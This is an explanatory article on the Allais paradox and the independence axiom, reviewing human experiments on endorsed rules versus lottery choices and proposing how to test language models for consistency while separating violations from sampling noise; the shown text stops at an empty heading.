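# Do language models follow the independence axiom they endorse? Stated principles and lottery choices

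## What does the independence axiom say, and how do Allais choices break it?

The independence axiom, a principle of decision theory, holds that when two gambles have a part in common, that part should not affect the choice between them. A language model can explain and endorse this axiom within a few sentences. The question is whether it also follows the axiom when a choice looks nothing like a textbook problem, and whether arguments for or against the axiom change its choices.

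The test comes from the French economist Maurice Allais, who in 1952 devised a pair of gambling problems in which many careful people break the axiom. Economists, psychologists and philosophers have argued ever since about whether these choices are mistakes or the axiom is wrong.

### Lotteries, utility and the axiom

In decision theory, a lottery is a list of outcomes with a stated probability for each. Its expected value is the sum of each amount multiplied by its probability, so a 50% chance of $100 has an expected value of $50. Most people do not value money in strict proportion to the amount, since a second $100,000 changes a life less than the first did. Expected utility accounts for this by replacing each amount x in the sum with u(x), a number for how much the chooser values x.

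The only rule of expected utility theory is to prefer the lottery with the higher expected utility. The utility function u can differ from person to person, so a cautious chooser and a fairly reckless one can both follow the rule. Choosing a safe option is therefore never a violation on its own.

The case for the rule starts from a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s. *The Allais paradox* (Mongin, 2019) sets out a version with three conditions on a person's preferences. First, the person can rank any two lotteries, and the rankings never run in a circle. Second, the rankings are continuous, in a technical sense that rules out sudden jumps. Third, they satisfy independence. A person meets all three conditions if and only if they choose as if computing expected utilities with some utility function u.

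Independence concerns mixtures. Take lotteries L, M and N and a number α strictly between 0 and 1. The mixture αL + (1−α)N is the lottery that gives L with probability α and N with probability 1−α. Writing ≻ for "the person prefers the left one to the right one", the axiom is:

L ≻ M if and only if αL + (1−α)N ≻ αM + (1−α)N

With α = 1/2, the mixture is a coin toss. On heads, the person gets L or M, depending on their choice before the toss, and on tails they get N either way. Someone who prefers L to M should also prefer the toss with L to the toss with M, whatever N is.

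Von Neumann and Morgenstern's list of axioms, reprinted in *A history of the Allais paradox* (Heukelom, 2014), does not include the independence axiom in quite this form. Other economists worked it out over the next few years. Paul Samuelson centred his defence of expected utility on it at a conference on risk in Paris in May 1952, where Allais led the opposition.

### A common consequence problem

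In 1979, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published a version of Allais's problem with smaller prizes. Nobandegani, Rish and Shultz (2024), in *Decision-Making Paradoxes in Humans vs Machines*, write it in a general form. Option A pays $2,500 with probability 33%, an amount z with probability 66%, and nothing with probability 1%. Option B pays $2,400 with probability 34% and z with probability 66%. The amount z is called the common consequence because both options pay it with the same probability.

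One way to run both options is to draw a single ticket from a hundred.

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, with z = $2,400 | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
| B, with z = $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| A, with z = $0 | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |
| B, with z = $0 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

When z is $2,400, B pays $2,400 for certain, while A adds a 33% chance of an extra $100 and a 1% risk of getting nothing. When z is zero, B pays $2,400 on 34 tickets and A pays $2,500 on 33. The two versions of the problem differ only on tickets 35 to 100, where A and B both pay z.

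The algebra is short:

EU(A) = 0.33·u(2,500) + 0.66·u(z) + 0.01·u(0)

EU(B) = 0.34·u(2,400) + 0.66·u(z)

EU(A) − EU(B) = 0.33·u(2,500) + 0.01·u(0) − 0.34·u(2,400)

The term 0.66·u(z) occurs in both sums and cancels, so changing z cannot change which option has the higher expected utility. Since the zero point of a utility scale is arbitrary, we can set u(0) = 0. Then A has the higher expected utility if u(2,400) is less than 33/34 (about 97%) of u(2,500), and B does if it is more. The ratio may well be above 33/34 for a cautious person and below it for a bolder one, but it cannot be both for the same person.

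The same result follows directly from the axiom. Let L pay $2,500 with probability 33/34 and nothing with probability 1/34, let M be $2,400 for certain, let N be z for certain, and set α = 0.34. Then αL + (1−α)N is A, and αM + (1−α)N is B. Someone who follows the axiom must therefore choose A at every value of z if they prefer L to M, and B at every value of z if they prefer M to L.

That leaves two pairs of answers that are consistent with expected utility (A both times, or B both times) and two that violate it. Allais choices are B when B is certain and A when neither option is. The opposite pair, A when B is certain and B when neither option is, violates the axiom just as much, but Mongin notes that people who violate it mostly make Allais choices.

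In Kahneman and Tversky's data, 18% of participants chose A when z was $2,400, and 83% chose A when z was zero. According to Mongin, 61% of participants made the Allais pair of choices, B in the first problem and A in the second. That figure doesn't quite fit the other two, which imply that at least 65% made the pair if everyone answered both problems. Perhaps some people skipped a question. Kahneman and Tversky had tuned the amounts carefully, and their 61% was the highest violation rate in five early studies. The other four found rates between 27% and 42%.

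The amounts are tuned so that the two options have nearly equal expected values. With z = $2,400 they are $2,409 for A and $2,400 for B, and with z = 0 they are $825 and $816. The gap is $9 both times, so someone who cares only about expected value chooses A twice. The expected values in Allais's own choices were much further apart. His first choice was between 100 million French francs for certain and a gamble with a 10% chance of 500 million, an 89% chance of 100 million and a 1% chance of nothing. His second was between an 11% chance of 100 million and a 10% chance of 500 million. At the exchange rate that Heukelom cites, 100 million francs was about $285,000 in 1952 money. The gamble in the first choice has an expected value of 139 million francs, but people still turn it down for the certain 100 million because most of them would find life with that amount quite good enough.

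### A common ratio problem

Independence also fails in a problem with no shared prize to cancel. Option A pays $4,000 with probability 80% and option B pays $3,000 for certain. Now divide both winning probabilities by four, so that A pays $4,000 with probability 20% and B pays $3,000 with probability 25%. Writing r for the factor (1 in the original problem, 1/4 in the reduced one), the difference is

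EU(A) − EU(B) = r × [0.8·u(4,000) + 0.2·u(0) − u(3,000)]

A positive r changes the size of this number but not its sign, so the choice should be the same in both problems. The reduced options are the original ones mixed with "nothing" at α = 1/4. Nobandegani and colleagues report that 20% of Kahneman and Tversky's participants chose the $4,000 gamble over the sure $3,000, but 65% chose it when both probabilities were reduced.

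In his survey of the experiments, Mongin reports that violations are clearly more frequent in common ratio problems than in common consequence problems. He cautions that most of the studies start from an option with a certain outcome, which probably raises the violation rates. Certainty does not explain all the violations, since experimenters have also found common consequence violations when no option was certain.

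### Events and probabilities

The statistician Leonard Savage, who was also at the Paris conference, wanted a broader theory that covered choices in which nobody supplies the probabilities. In place of independence he used the sure-thing principle, under which the chooser ignores any event in which both options give the same result.

In *On rereading Savage*, Pawitan and Lee (2021) explain the sure-thing principle with a race between three horses, here called Ash, Birch and Cedar. One bet pays $100 if Ash wins, and another pays $100 if Birch wins. If both bets are changed to also pay $100 if Cedar wins, someone who preferred the bet on Ash should still prefer it, because a Cedar win still pays the same under both bets. This argument uses no probabilities. The sure-thing principle is about events (which horse wins), whereas independence is about lotteries, where the probabilities are given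 and nobody needs to know which event produces which prize.

The ticket table links the sure-thing principle to the independence axiom because each column is an event with a known probability, since every ticket has a one in a hundred chance. The sure-thing principle lets us cross out the column for tickets 35 to 100, which leaves the same small problem for either value of z.

Pawitan and Lee treat the two conditions as equivalent once the probabilities are known. Mongin is more guarded, and a good example from the economist Ole Hagen supports his caution. The table above shows only one way to arrange the prizes. If z is zero and A's 33 winning tickets move from 2–34 to 68–100, A still pays $2,500 with probability 33%, so it is the same lottery. But A and B now pay the same only on tickets 35 to 67, and crossing those out leaves B winning on 34 tickets and A winning on a different 33. This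 differs from the problem that remains when z is $2,400, so the sure-thing principle doesn't require the same choice in both.

So the table persuades only someone who also accepts that the probabilities of the prizes matter and the tickets that carry them don't. This is a natural assumption for a lottery, and the algebra of expected utility relies on it. The step from the axiom to the problem used a related assumption, that A is equivalent to a two-stage gamble containing L. Someone could make Allais choices because they reject that assumption, while still accepting independence. Most decision theorists blame independence all the same, though Mongin describes their reasons as a mixture of logic, intuition and mathematical convenience. People also make Allais choices when the prizes are laid out in a way that suits Savage's argument, which gives some support to blaming independence. In an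 early experiment by Kenneth MacCrimmon, business people chose between investments that depended on which of 100 balls was drawn from an urn, with the prizes lined up as in the ticket table, and about 40% still made Allais choices.

A third principle, the "independence of irrelevant alternatives", has a similar name but concerns which options are available. In one common form, someone who would choose soup over salad should not switch to salad on learning that pie is also available. In voting theory, where Kenneth Arrow made a version famous, it requires that a group's ranking of two candidates depend only on how the voters rank those two. Pawitan and Lee call Arrow's condition related to Savage's, and the two are similar in that both require the chooser to disregard something. But an Allais problem always has exactly two options, so a person can break the independence axiom in every Allais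 problem without ever being swayed by an added option.

### The shared tickets: two views

Samuelson's argument for the axiom, as Mongin reconstructs it, starts with someone who already prefers L to M. They compare two mixtures, one giving L with probability α and the other giving M with probability α, and both giving N otherwise. In the case where both mixtures give N, they have no reason to favour either one. Their choice should therefore depend only on the other case, where they are choosing between L and M and already prefer L. The same argument applies to the tickets. If the draw is a number from 35 to 100, it makes no difference whether the person chose A or B. So they should decide as though the ticket will be one of the first 34, and z does not appear on those tickets. Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2020) recount in *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning* that Savage first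 made the Allais choices himself, then found this argument convincing enough to change one of them.

The argument shows that the two answers must match, but not which one to give up. Pawitan and Lee emphasize that someone who has made Allais choices can restore consistency by taking the gamble both times or by playing safe both times, and that the sure-thing principle gives no reason to prefer either.

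Allais argued that a rational person need not follow expected utility, so he did not think that people who chose his way were mistaken. Mongin's main historical point is that later economists forgot this was a claim about rationality and treated the paradox as a finding about behaviour. Hardly anyone at the Paris conference believed that expected utility described real people, and Samuelson himself said it was "rather insignificant" for explaining actual behaviour. Allais choices satisfy the only three requirements that Allais placed on a rational person's choices: they form a consistent order, they use objective probabilities where there are any, and they never favour a lottery that gives a worse chance of reaching every level of prize.

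Allais also had two positive arguments. The simpler one is that certainty is worth having. A very prudent person who is offered a good sum for certain may reasonably refuse to risk it. When both options are risky, there is no guarantee to protect, so the same person may reasonably choose by the size of the prizes.

His other argument is more general and challenges Samuelson's reasoning directly. Allais held that the chances in a lottery complement one another, so nobody can value them one at a time. For example, the value of 34 tickets paying $2,400 depends on what the other 66 pay. If the others also pay $2,400, the 34 tickets make that amount certain, but if the others pay nothing, the 34 offer only a 34% chance of it. Samuelson, he said, had reasoned as if the first stage of the draw were already over, when in fact the person has to choose while any ticket could still be drawn.

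This argument does not depend on certainty. At the same conference, the engineer Georges Morlat illustrated this with a choice between two gambles that carry a small risk of the guillotine. One has a 1% risk of death, a 49% chance of 1,000 francs and a 50% chance of 2,000. The other has a 2% risk of death, a 48% chance of 1,000 francs and a 50% chance of a million. Many people choose the gamble with the 1% risk. Replacing the 48% chance of 1,000 francs that both gambles share with a 48% chance of the guillotine raises the risks of death to 49% and 50%. Many of the same people then choose the gamble with the million, and Morlat did not find them unreasonable. The axiom forbids this switch because the 48% chance leads to the same outcome in both gambles each time.

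Some defenders of Allais choices appeal to regret. A person who turns down a guaranteed $2,400 and wins nothing knows exactly what they gave up. If neither option is certain, and A and B run on separate draws, losing with A hurts less because B would probably have lost too (66 times in 100). Someone who foresees this difference can take it into account when choosing. The argument depends on the separate draws, though people often don't mention them. In the ticket table, a person who chose A and drew ticket 1 wins nothing and knows that B would have paid $2,400, whichever value z takes. If regret depends only on comparing those two amounts, it can't justify Allais choices in the table.

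An advocate of the axiom can also accept the regret and deny that the choices violate independence. "Nothing, after refusing a sure $2,400" might be a worse outcome than "nothing", in which case the two problems no longer share their outcomes and independence does not apply. But almost any pair of choices can be defended this way, and an axiom that no choice can break gives little guidance. The remaining disagreement is fairly narrow. Savage thought the axiom should hold because only one ticket is ever drawn. Allais thought that a person choosing before the draw is choosing a whole lottery, so how its prizes and probabilities are spread can matter.

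### How a language model produces an answer

Developers train a language model on a very large amount of text to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Given everything in the conversation so far, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the answer is complete. The software usually picks at random, in proportion to the probabilities, which is called "sampling". The same lottery question can therefore get "A" on one run and "B" on the next.

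A setting called temperature controls how randomly a model picks each token. The model gives every candidate token i a score s(i), and at temperature T the probability of that token is proportional to exp(s(i)/T). Suppose that at T = 1 the model would answer "A" 75% of the time and "B" 25%, odds of 3 to 1. At T = 0.5 the odds become 9 to 1, so "A" comes up 90% of the time. At T = 2 they fall to about 1.7 to 1, or 63%. As T approaches zero, the top-scoring token wins almost every time, whether it was ahead by 51 to 49 or by 99 to 1. Nobandegani and colleagues set the temperature to zero, as other researchers had before them, when they gave both of Kahneman and Tversky's problems to OpenAI's GPT-4 (a 2023 model, long since superseded).

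The two halves of an Allais problem are best asked in separate conversations. Within one conversation, the model's first answer is part of the input for its second, and the two may match for that reason alone. Nothing carries over to a fresh conversation if any feature for remembering earlier chats is off. A researcher can also ask a model the same question in hundreds of fresh conversations, which is impossible with a person, who remembers having answered.

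A researcher can ask the model for just a letter, so that the choice is the first thing it produces, or let it write out its reasoning first, so that the letter depends on that reasoning. On the problem above, GPT-4 wrote out the calculation of A's expected value, $2,409, and compared it with B's $2,400 before naming a choice. Reasoning models are trained to write such intermediate steps by default, sometimes at great length and sometimes where the user cannot see them. These steps are sampled like the rest of the output, so two runs on the same question may start differently, one by computing expected values and the other by remarking that $2,400 is guaranteed, and end with different choices.

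## What did people do when asked to accept the axiom and shown arguments about it?

Savage encountered Allais's problems over lunch at the Paris conference in 1952 and immediately made the Allais choices. Two years later he published an account of how he changed his mind, which Dietrich and colleagues examine. He kept the certain prize in the first problem, but in the second he switched from the gamble with the larger prize to the safer one, which had a slightly better chance of winning. He still felt drawn to his original answers, but he concluded that "in reversing my preference between Gambles 3 and 4 I have corrected an error".

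Dietrich and colleagues test this reasoning against the philosopher John Broome's objection that many writers describe what rationality requires and then assume that anyone who believes in the requirement can reason their way to meeting it. The belief alone may not help much, because a person can be sure that their two answers ought to match and still want the certain prize in one problem and the bigger prize in the other. In their view, Savage avoids the objection because he looked at the two problems in a new way, as a draw of tickets, and found that he now preferred a different gamble, without starting from what rationality requires. So people can reach the axiom by reasoning, and one person can persuade another to accept it.

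They don't go on to conclude, as many behavioural economists do, that an outsider can tell where someone has gone wrong and correct it for them. Suppose a person chooses x over y, y over z, and z over x. To be consistent, they must change at least one of these choices, but the choices themselves don't show which one. The same is true of Allais choices, since Savage could have given up either answer.

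Savage was defending his own theory, so his change of mind is weak evidence about anyone else. In 2010 the economist Itzhak Gilboa proposed a more general test, that behavior is rational for a person if they don't want to change it after seeing an analysis of it. Kahneman and Tversky had written in 1979 that people normally correct inconsistencies of this kind once they notice them, although Tversky had helped collect evidence against this in 1974.

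### Arguments against a person's own choices

In 1974 Paul Slovic and Tversky gave 29 people Allais's problem with imaginary prizes. Participants whose choices violated the independence axiom then read Savage's argument for following it, while those whose choices were consistent with the axiom read Allais's argument for violating it. Everyone then chose again.

*When Choices Are Mistakes* (Nielsen and Rehbeck, 2022) reports that few participants revised their answers after reading why they had broken the axiom, and that violating it remained the most common pattern. In a second experiment, Slovic and Tversky had participants rate how much they agreed with the arguments. The arguments always concerned a particular decision, so participants never had to accept or reject the axiom as a general rule.

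A sample of 29 people with no money at stake is weak evidence, but the result was influential. *Reconsidering mistakes* (Bayle, Dubois and Varaine, 2026) describes how most researchers came to see violations of the axiom as stable preferences rather than mistakes.

Economists at the University of Osnabrück later repeated the test with 147 people and real prizes. Participants made 30 choices online, two of which formed an Allais problem. The screen showed each lottery as a strip of tickets numbered from 1 to 100, and tickets 26 to 100 paid the same whichever option a person took. The experimenters then showed participants their two Allais choices with one argument against them, which they presented as the view of some economists and stressed that nobody had to follow. Participants made both choices again, and one of their 32 answers, drawn at random, determined their pay.

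| First answers | Argument read | People | Then consistent | Then Allais choices | Then the opposite violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | Allais's | 87 | 54 | 31 | 2 |
| Violating | Savage's | 60 | 32 | 19 | 9 |

The number of people who violated the sure-thing principle hardly changed, going from 60 to 61, but 32 people switched from violating it to following it and 33 switched the other way. Violations were at first split fairly evenly between Allais choices and the opposite pair. After the arguments, 50 were Allais choices and 11 were the opposite pair. The study gave nobody an argument for the opposite pair, which helps explain the shift.

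*Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (Herweg, Hippel and colleagues, 2026) treats this experiment as confirming Slovic and Tversky's finding, which seems right as far as persistence goes. The experimenters also concluded that Allais's argument was more persuasive than Savage's, because 31 people switched from consistent answers to Allais choices and only 16 switched the other way. But far more people could have switched in the first direction. All 87 consistent participants read Allais's argument, whereas the published totals imply that only 33 to 42 people initially made Allais choices. About 36% of the consistent participants switched after reading Allais's argument, and between 38% and 48% of the Allais choosers switched after reading Savage's, so neither argument was clearly more persuasive.

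Savage's argument was more persuasive to people who had made the opposite pair of choices, which has no well-known defence. Well over half of them changed their answers to be consistent.

Nobody in the experiment chose again without reading an argument, so some people might have switched anyway. A consistent person who changes one answer at random is about as likely to end up with the opposite violation as with Allais choices. The table shows only 2 people with the opposite violation, against 31 with Allais choices. This is a rough check, but it suggests that most of the 31 were probably responding to what they had read. They may also have wanted to please the experimenters, though one would then expect both arguments to work about equally well. In fact, 53% of the people who read Savage's argument came round to it. A doctoral thesis from Osnabrück compared this procedure with one in which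 everybody reads both arguments, and found people about equally likely to switch under either.

### Choosing the rule first

Nielsen and Rehbeck reversed the procedure by having participants choose general rules before seeing any lotteries. They then showed participants where their lottery choices had broken those rules. The main experiment had 110 participants, mostly Ohio State University undergraduates, who earned about $14 each.

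Participants first considered 18 rules, drawn as diagrams in which coloured circles stood for unknown lotteries with prizes of up to $30. For each rule, they chose either to have the experimenters apply it for them or to make the later choice themselves.

The decision could affect their pay. If the draw at the end picked independence, participants who had selected it would choose between two lotteries and receive the mixture that followed from their choice, while the others would choose between the mixtures directly. Anyone who expected exceptions to the rule had a reason not to select it, although someone who wanted to save effort had a reason to do so.

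Some people will agree to any rule an experimenter shows them, so Nielsen and Rehbeck paired each of six axioms with a control rule that reverses its conclusion. The control rule for independence gives someone who prefers L to M the mixture containing M, which nobody has reason to want. Six meaningless rules helped to hide the pairing. Independence was selected by 83% of participants and its reversal by 14%. According to the online appendix to Nielsen and Rehbeck's *When Choices Are Mistakes*, 60% of participants selected all six axioms, 64.5% selected no control rule, and 39% did both. Most people were distinguishing the axioms from the control rules, although about a third accepted at least one control rule.

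The instructions, reprinted in the appendix, may partly account for the 83%. To explain mixtures, Nielsen and Rehbeck showed participants a sample rule that amounts to independence for one fixed proportion. They then showed a rule under which anyone who prefers L to M also prefers a mixture of L and M to M alone, and remarked that many people would find it desirable. This second rule is independence in the special case where N is the same lottery as M. Nielsen and Rehbeck write that they kept the tested rules out of the instructions, but these two examples are very close to independence.

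### Choices that broke the chosen rule

The participants then made 33 lottery choices, six of which made up three tests of independence. One test, a small common ratio problem, offered a choice between $10 for certain and an 80% chance of $13.50, and elsewhere in the sequence a choice between a 25% chance of $10 and a 20% chance of $13.50. Of the people who had selected independence, 75% violated it at least once in the three tests.

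Selecting the axiom did not make people more likely to obey it. Nielsen and Rehbeck had a larger sample for this in a later online experiment on independence alone, with 500 college-educated Americans. Those who had selected the axiom broke it in 42% of the tests, and those who had not broke it in 39%. (Bayle and colleagues quote the second figure as 29%, which must be a slip, because a gap that wide would be statistically significant in a sample of this size and neither team found one.)

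Some of these violations are probably just wavering. In the laboratory, Nielsen and Rehbeck also repeated two questions unchanged to test a rule they called consistency, choosing questions on which people tend to be nearly indifferent. Participants who had selected that rule still changed their answers roughly 28% of the time, not far below the 35% rate at which people who had selected independence broke it.

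People responded quite differently to the two kinds of conflict, though. The last part of the experiment showed participants each rule they had selected beside the choices that broke it. They could change their lottery choices, drop the rule, do both, or change nothing, and the revised answers could also determine their pay. Participants changed an answer to restore consistency 79% of the time when they had answered an identical question in two different ways, and 34% of the time when their choices conflicted with independence.

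| Rule selected and then broken | Violations | Left in conflict | Dropped the rule | Changed lottery choices to fit | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence, laboratory | 96 | 47% | 16% | 34% | 3% |
| Its control rule, laboratory | 29 | 38% | 28% | 24% | 10% |
| Independence, online | 471 | 40% | 24% | 31% | 5% |
| Its control rule, online | 216 | 41% | 22% | 31% | 6% |

Nielsen and Rehbeck's best-known result pools all six axioms. When participants' lottery choices conflicted with an axiom they had accepted, they changed the choices to fit the axiom in 47% of cases and dropped the axiom in only 13%. The percentages count violations, and one person could contribute several. From this result, Nielsen and Rehbeck infer that many violations are mistakes by people's own standards. The evidence for this is weaker for independence than for the average axiom. People who resolved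 a conflict with independence favoured the axiom, by about two to one in the laboratory, but the most common response was to leave the conflict unresolved.

Online, participants changed their lottery choices to fit the control rule, a reversed version of the independence axiom, in 31% of conflicts, exactly as often as they did to fit the real axiom. Because the control rule has nothing to recommend it, the matching rate for independence can't show that people recognized an error. They may have been following whatever rule they had selected, or may not have understood the control rule well enough to see what was wrong with it. Nielsen and Rehbeck found that participants with lower scores on comprehension questions were more likely to select the control rule, so confusion surely explains part of the result.

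The original tests treated several answers from the same person as unrelated. Bayle and colleagues re-analysed the data with methods that account for this, and found significantly more correction towards the real rule than towards its control for only two of the six axioms. Independence was not one of them, either in the laboratory or online.

The appendix also gives results for each test separately. In the two tests of independence that included a certain prize, participants changed their lottery choices to fit the axiom in 22 of 74 violations. In the other test, where every option was risky, they did so in 11 of 22. The numbers are small and the tests differ in other ways, but the lower rate with a certain prize is what one would expect if, as Allais thought, people value certainty for itself and don't regard this as a mistake.

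Nielsen and Rehbeck suggest that fatigue explains some of the unresolved conflicts. Participants left 31% of conflicts unresolved at their first opportunity to revise and 40% at their last, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In another version of the experiment, where making one's own choice cost $1 and participants faced more revisions, the figures were 33% and 65%. Fatigue probably accounts for part of the 47%. Other participants may have left conflicts in place deliberately, since a person can like a rule in general and still want an exception.

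In an online experiment by Nielsen and Rehbeck, more reflective participants were not more likely to correct their violations of independence, as we would expect if violations were slips that careful thought removes. The experiment measured reflection with ten puzzles in which the answer that comes to mind first is wrong. Participants with below-average scores changed their lottery choices to fit the axiom 36% of the time and dropped the axiom 17% of the time. Those with above-average scores were about as likely to drop the axiom (30%) as to change their choices (27%), and they left fewer conflicts unresolved.

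### Later changes to the procedure

Daniel Benjamin, Mark Fontana and Miles Kimball had earlier used a method that never showed participants an axiom. Their survey about saving for retirement presented the same decision in several forms, such as a simple lottery and a lottery in stages. Anyone who accepts the relevant axioms should give the same answer to every form. The researchers then showed participants their conflicting answers side by side, explained the inconsistency and invited them to revise their answers over several rounds. Herweg and colleagues report that participants on average moved towards what independence implies.

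Participants in this procedure have not already endorsed a rule that they might feel tempted to follow, and the results support the axiom more than those of the Osnabrück experiment did. But Nielsen and Rehbeck point out that a participant who revises an answer in such a survey has not expressed a view on any general rule. It is also easier to reconcile two answers to what is visibly the same question than a pair of Allais choices, where the problems look different and that difference is what attracts people.

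Herweg and colleagues kept the three parts of Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment but tried to remove anything that might favour the axioms. They ran their version in Bonn with 237 participants in the main groups. They dropped the control rules, reasoning that absurd rules make the sensible ones look better, and called each axiom a "choice assistant". Participants reviewed all their choices related to an axiom together, whether or not they had broken it. Most of the lottery problems also showed which numbers in a random draw led to which prize, so that people could see when they might regret a choice.

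Of the four principles they tested, the nearest to the mixture axiom, which they did not test, is branch independence. It requires the same choice in both versions of a common consequence problem. About 40% of participants selected it, compared with 82% in Nielsen and Rehbeck's laboratory. Once again, the people who selected it were no better at following it. They broke it at least once in 44% of cases, compared with 38% for those who did not select it.

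Herweg and colleagues call a violation intentional if the person ultimately rejects the axiom and still breaks it, and a mistake if the person ultimately accepts the axiom and corrects their choices. They set aside other combinations as unclear. Across all four principles, about 70% of the clear cases were intentional. For branch independence the share was 91%, or roughly 58 people, compared with 6 whose violations were mistakes.

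That result depends heavily on the scoring. Participants kept their original decision about an axiom in about 90% of cases. Someone who declined branch independence at the start, broke it and then changed nothing counts as an intentional violator, while someone who selected it, broke it and changed nothing counts as unclear. Keeping the original decision can therefore add to the intentional total but never to the mistakes. When Herweg and colleagues counted only people who had selected the axiom at the start, as Nielsen and Rehbeck had done, the intentional share for branch independence fell from 91% to 62.5%. With so few cases left, 62.5% is not reliably different from half.

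Bayle and colleagues also ran a new experiment with 451 participants in the United States. It tested the independence of irrelevant alternatives, a principle about adding options to a menu, so it doesn't bear directly on Allais choices. The principle was selected by 78% of participants, but 51% selected its reversal, which served as a control, so the 78% alone is not solid evidence of support. Participants still distinguished between the two when they revised their answers, correcting their violations at an average rate of 21% for the principle and 7% for the control.

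They explain the difference between the two principles by saying that independence is harder to apply because it involves mixtures, so people fail to recognize a violation even with the rule in front of them. Elsewhere in the paper, they say that people who violate independence are rejecting it. But a person who doesn't see the conflict has not rejected it, and a low rate of correction is compatible with either account.

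### Why the results differ

Nielsen and Rehbeck disagree with Herweg and colleagues largely because they count different people. Rescoring the same behavior moved the intentional share by about 30 percentage points for each of the four principles. Nielsen and Rehbeck's analysis of revisions leaves out people who refuse the rule and then break it, even though such people are the clearest example of what Allais had in mind.

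The studies also differ in whether participants saw a general rule or particular gambles first. The diagram for independence used coloured circles that could stand for any lottery, so participants saw no reminder that one of the lotteries might be a guaranteed prize. They could easily accept the rule in that form and discover the exception later. Slovic and Tversky's participants had just chosen between particular gambles, and the argument they read was about those gambles. No experiment has yet compared starting with the rule to starting with the gambles while keeping the rest of the procedure the same.

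People may also want to appear consistent. Nielsen and Rehbeck told participants that their choices were inconsistent with a rule they had selected, and showed them only the conflicts. They defend this as more neutral than an expert's argument, because participants are in effect taking their own advice. Benjamin and colleagues replied that participants still felt pressure to endorse the axioms and none to reject them. They may be right, since people also changed their choices to fit the online control rule. Nielsen and Rehbeck also never gave anyone a reason to break the axiom. The experimenters in Osnabrück did give a reason, and about a third of the consistent participants accepted it.

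The layout of the lotteries seems to matter less for this question. Herweg and colleagues gave another 112 people the same problems in Nielsen and Rehbeck's plain format, which lists each prize with its probability. The intentional share for branch independence was 86.5%, close to the 91% in the main groups. Layout had a large effect on whether people broke some of the other principles. More than half of participants in the main groups chose a lottery that was worse at every level of prize at least once, but nobody did in the plain format, which made the comparison easy to see.

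Endorsement of branch independence fell by half between the Ohio and Bonn studies, while the principle of avoiding plainly worse lotteries stayed popular (90% in Ohio and 83% in Bonn). Herweg and colleagues changed the name, diagrams, explanations and surrounding rules together, so it is unclear which change caused the drop.

### Endorsement, choice and argument in a test on models

A test on language models can follow the order of steps in Nielsen and Rehbeck and use the arguments from Slovic and Tversky. The researcher first states independence as a general rule, without mentioning a particular lottery, and asks whether the model's own choices should satisfy it. To see how much of the agreement is indiscriminate, the researcher asks the same question about the control rule in the same format. Nielsen and Rehbeck had people back their endorsement by letting the rule make a paid choice for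 them, and there is no obvious way to do this with a model.

The choice stage presents the two halves of each problem separately, without mentioning the axiom. In the human studies, comparing people who accepted the axiom with people who declined it showed that endorsement did not predict behaviour, which is a reason to record the choices of both groups of models too.

In the argument stage, the researcher shows the model its own pair of answers and an argument against them, then asks it to choose again. The researcher should do this whether or not the answers are consistent, and should let the model withdraw its endorsement of the axiom instead of changing its choices. The researcher can also restart the conversation from the same pair of answers and present Savage's argument, Allais's argument, or no argument before asking the model to choose again. The Osnabrück experiment did not include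 this comparison.

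## How can a violation be told from noise in a model's answers?

Suppose a language model chooses a sure $3,000 over an 80% chance of $4,000. In a fresh conversation, it then chooses a 20% chance of $4,000 over a 25% chance of $3,000. These are Allais choices, but each answer is a single draw from a random process, and another run might have produced the opposite pair or no conflict.

Setting the temperature to zero, as Nobandegani and colleagues did, makes a model's answers repeatable but doesn't settle whether a violation is noise. A model that leans only slightly towards the safe option in one problem and slightly towards the gamble in the other will appear to violate the axiom reliably, although a trivial change of wording could easily reverse its answers. If the model reasons before it answers, temperature zero produces only one line of reasoning, which may lead to a different answer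 from most sampled runs.

### A noisy chooser who obeys the axiom

People also give different answers when asked the same lottery question again. In *Common Ratio and Common Consequence Effects Arise from True Preferences*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and colleagues had 115 students in Zurich answer each question 11 times, with the repeats scattered through a session of 198 choices. On the 12 questions that made up Allais problems, students gave the same answer all 11 times in only 42% of cases, and every student changed their answer on at least one question.

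The simplest way to model this is to suppose that the chooser has a fixed utility function but compares the two expected utilities with some random error. Let d be the expected utility of the safe option minus that of the gamble at full probabilities, let s be the size of the error, and let r be the factor that scales the winning probabilities. If the error follows a logistic distribution (a bell-shaped curve), then

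P(safe) = 1 / (1 + exp(−r·d/s))

The temperature formula gives the same result for a model choosing between two letters if the difference between the letters' scores is proportional to the difference in expected utility. Readers can see the problem this assumption creates without accepting the assumption.

If a chooser picks the safe option 70% of the time at full probabilities, d/s is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. Dividing the winning probabilities by four cuts d/s to 0.21, and the formula then gives a 55% chance of picking the safe option. The chooser still prefers the safe option, but the difference between the options is a quarter as large and the error is as large as before, so the error outweighs the preference more often.

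Suppose a model picks the safe option 70% of the time in the first question and 55% of the time in the second. If the two answers come from separate conversations, it will choose safe then risky 31.5% of the time (0.70 × 0.45) and risky then safe 16.5% of the time (0.30 × 0.55). The Allais pattern, safe then risky, therefore appears nearly twice as often as the reverse, even though the underlying preference never violates the axiom.

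| Answers to the two problems | Common ratio (safe 70%, then 55%) | Common consequence (safe 70% both times) |
|---|---|---|
| Safe, safe | 39% | 49% |
| Safe, risky (Allais choices) | 31% | 21% |
| Risky, safe | 17% | 21% |
| Risky, risky | 13% | 9% |

Loomes (2005) complained in *Modelling the Stochastic Component of Behaviour in Experiments* that experimenters had given too little thought to how they model this randomness, even though the choice of model can determine what the data seem to show.

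The last column of the table shows why common consequence problems are better for telling a violation from noise. The shared prize z cancels out of the difference in expected utility, so changing it leaves the noisy chooser's rate at 70%. The two kinds of mismatched pair are then equally common, so a clear excess of Allais choices is evidence of something besides this noise.

This assumes that the error is equally large in both problems. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues found hints that people choose less erratically when one option is certain. If the error doubled when neither option was certain, 70% would fall to 60%, and Allais choices would again outnumber the opposite pair, by 28% to 18%.

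### Crossing 50%

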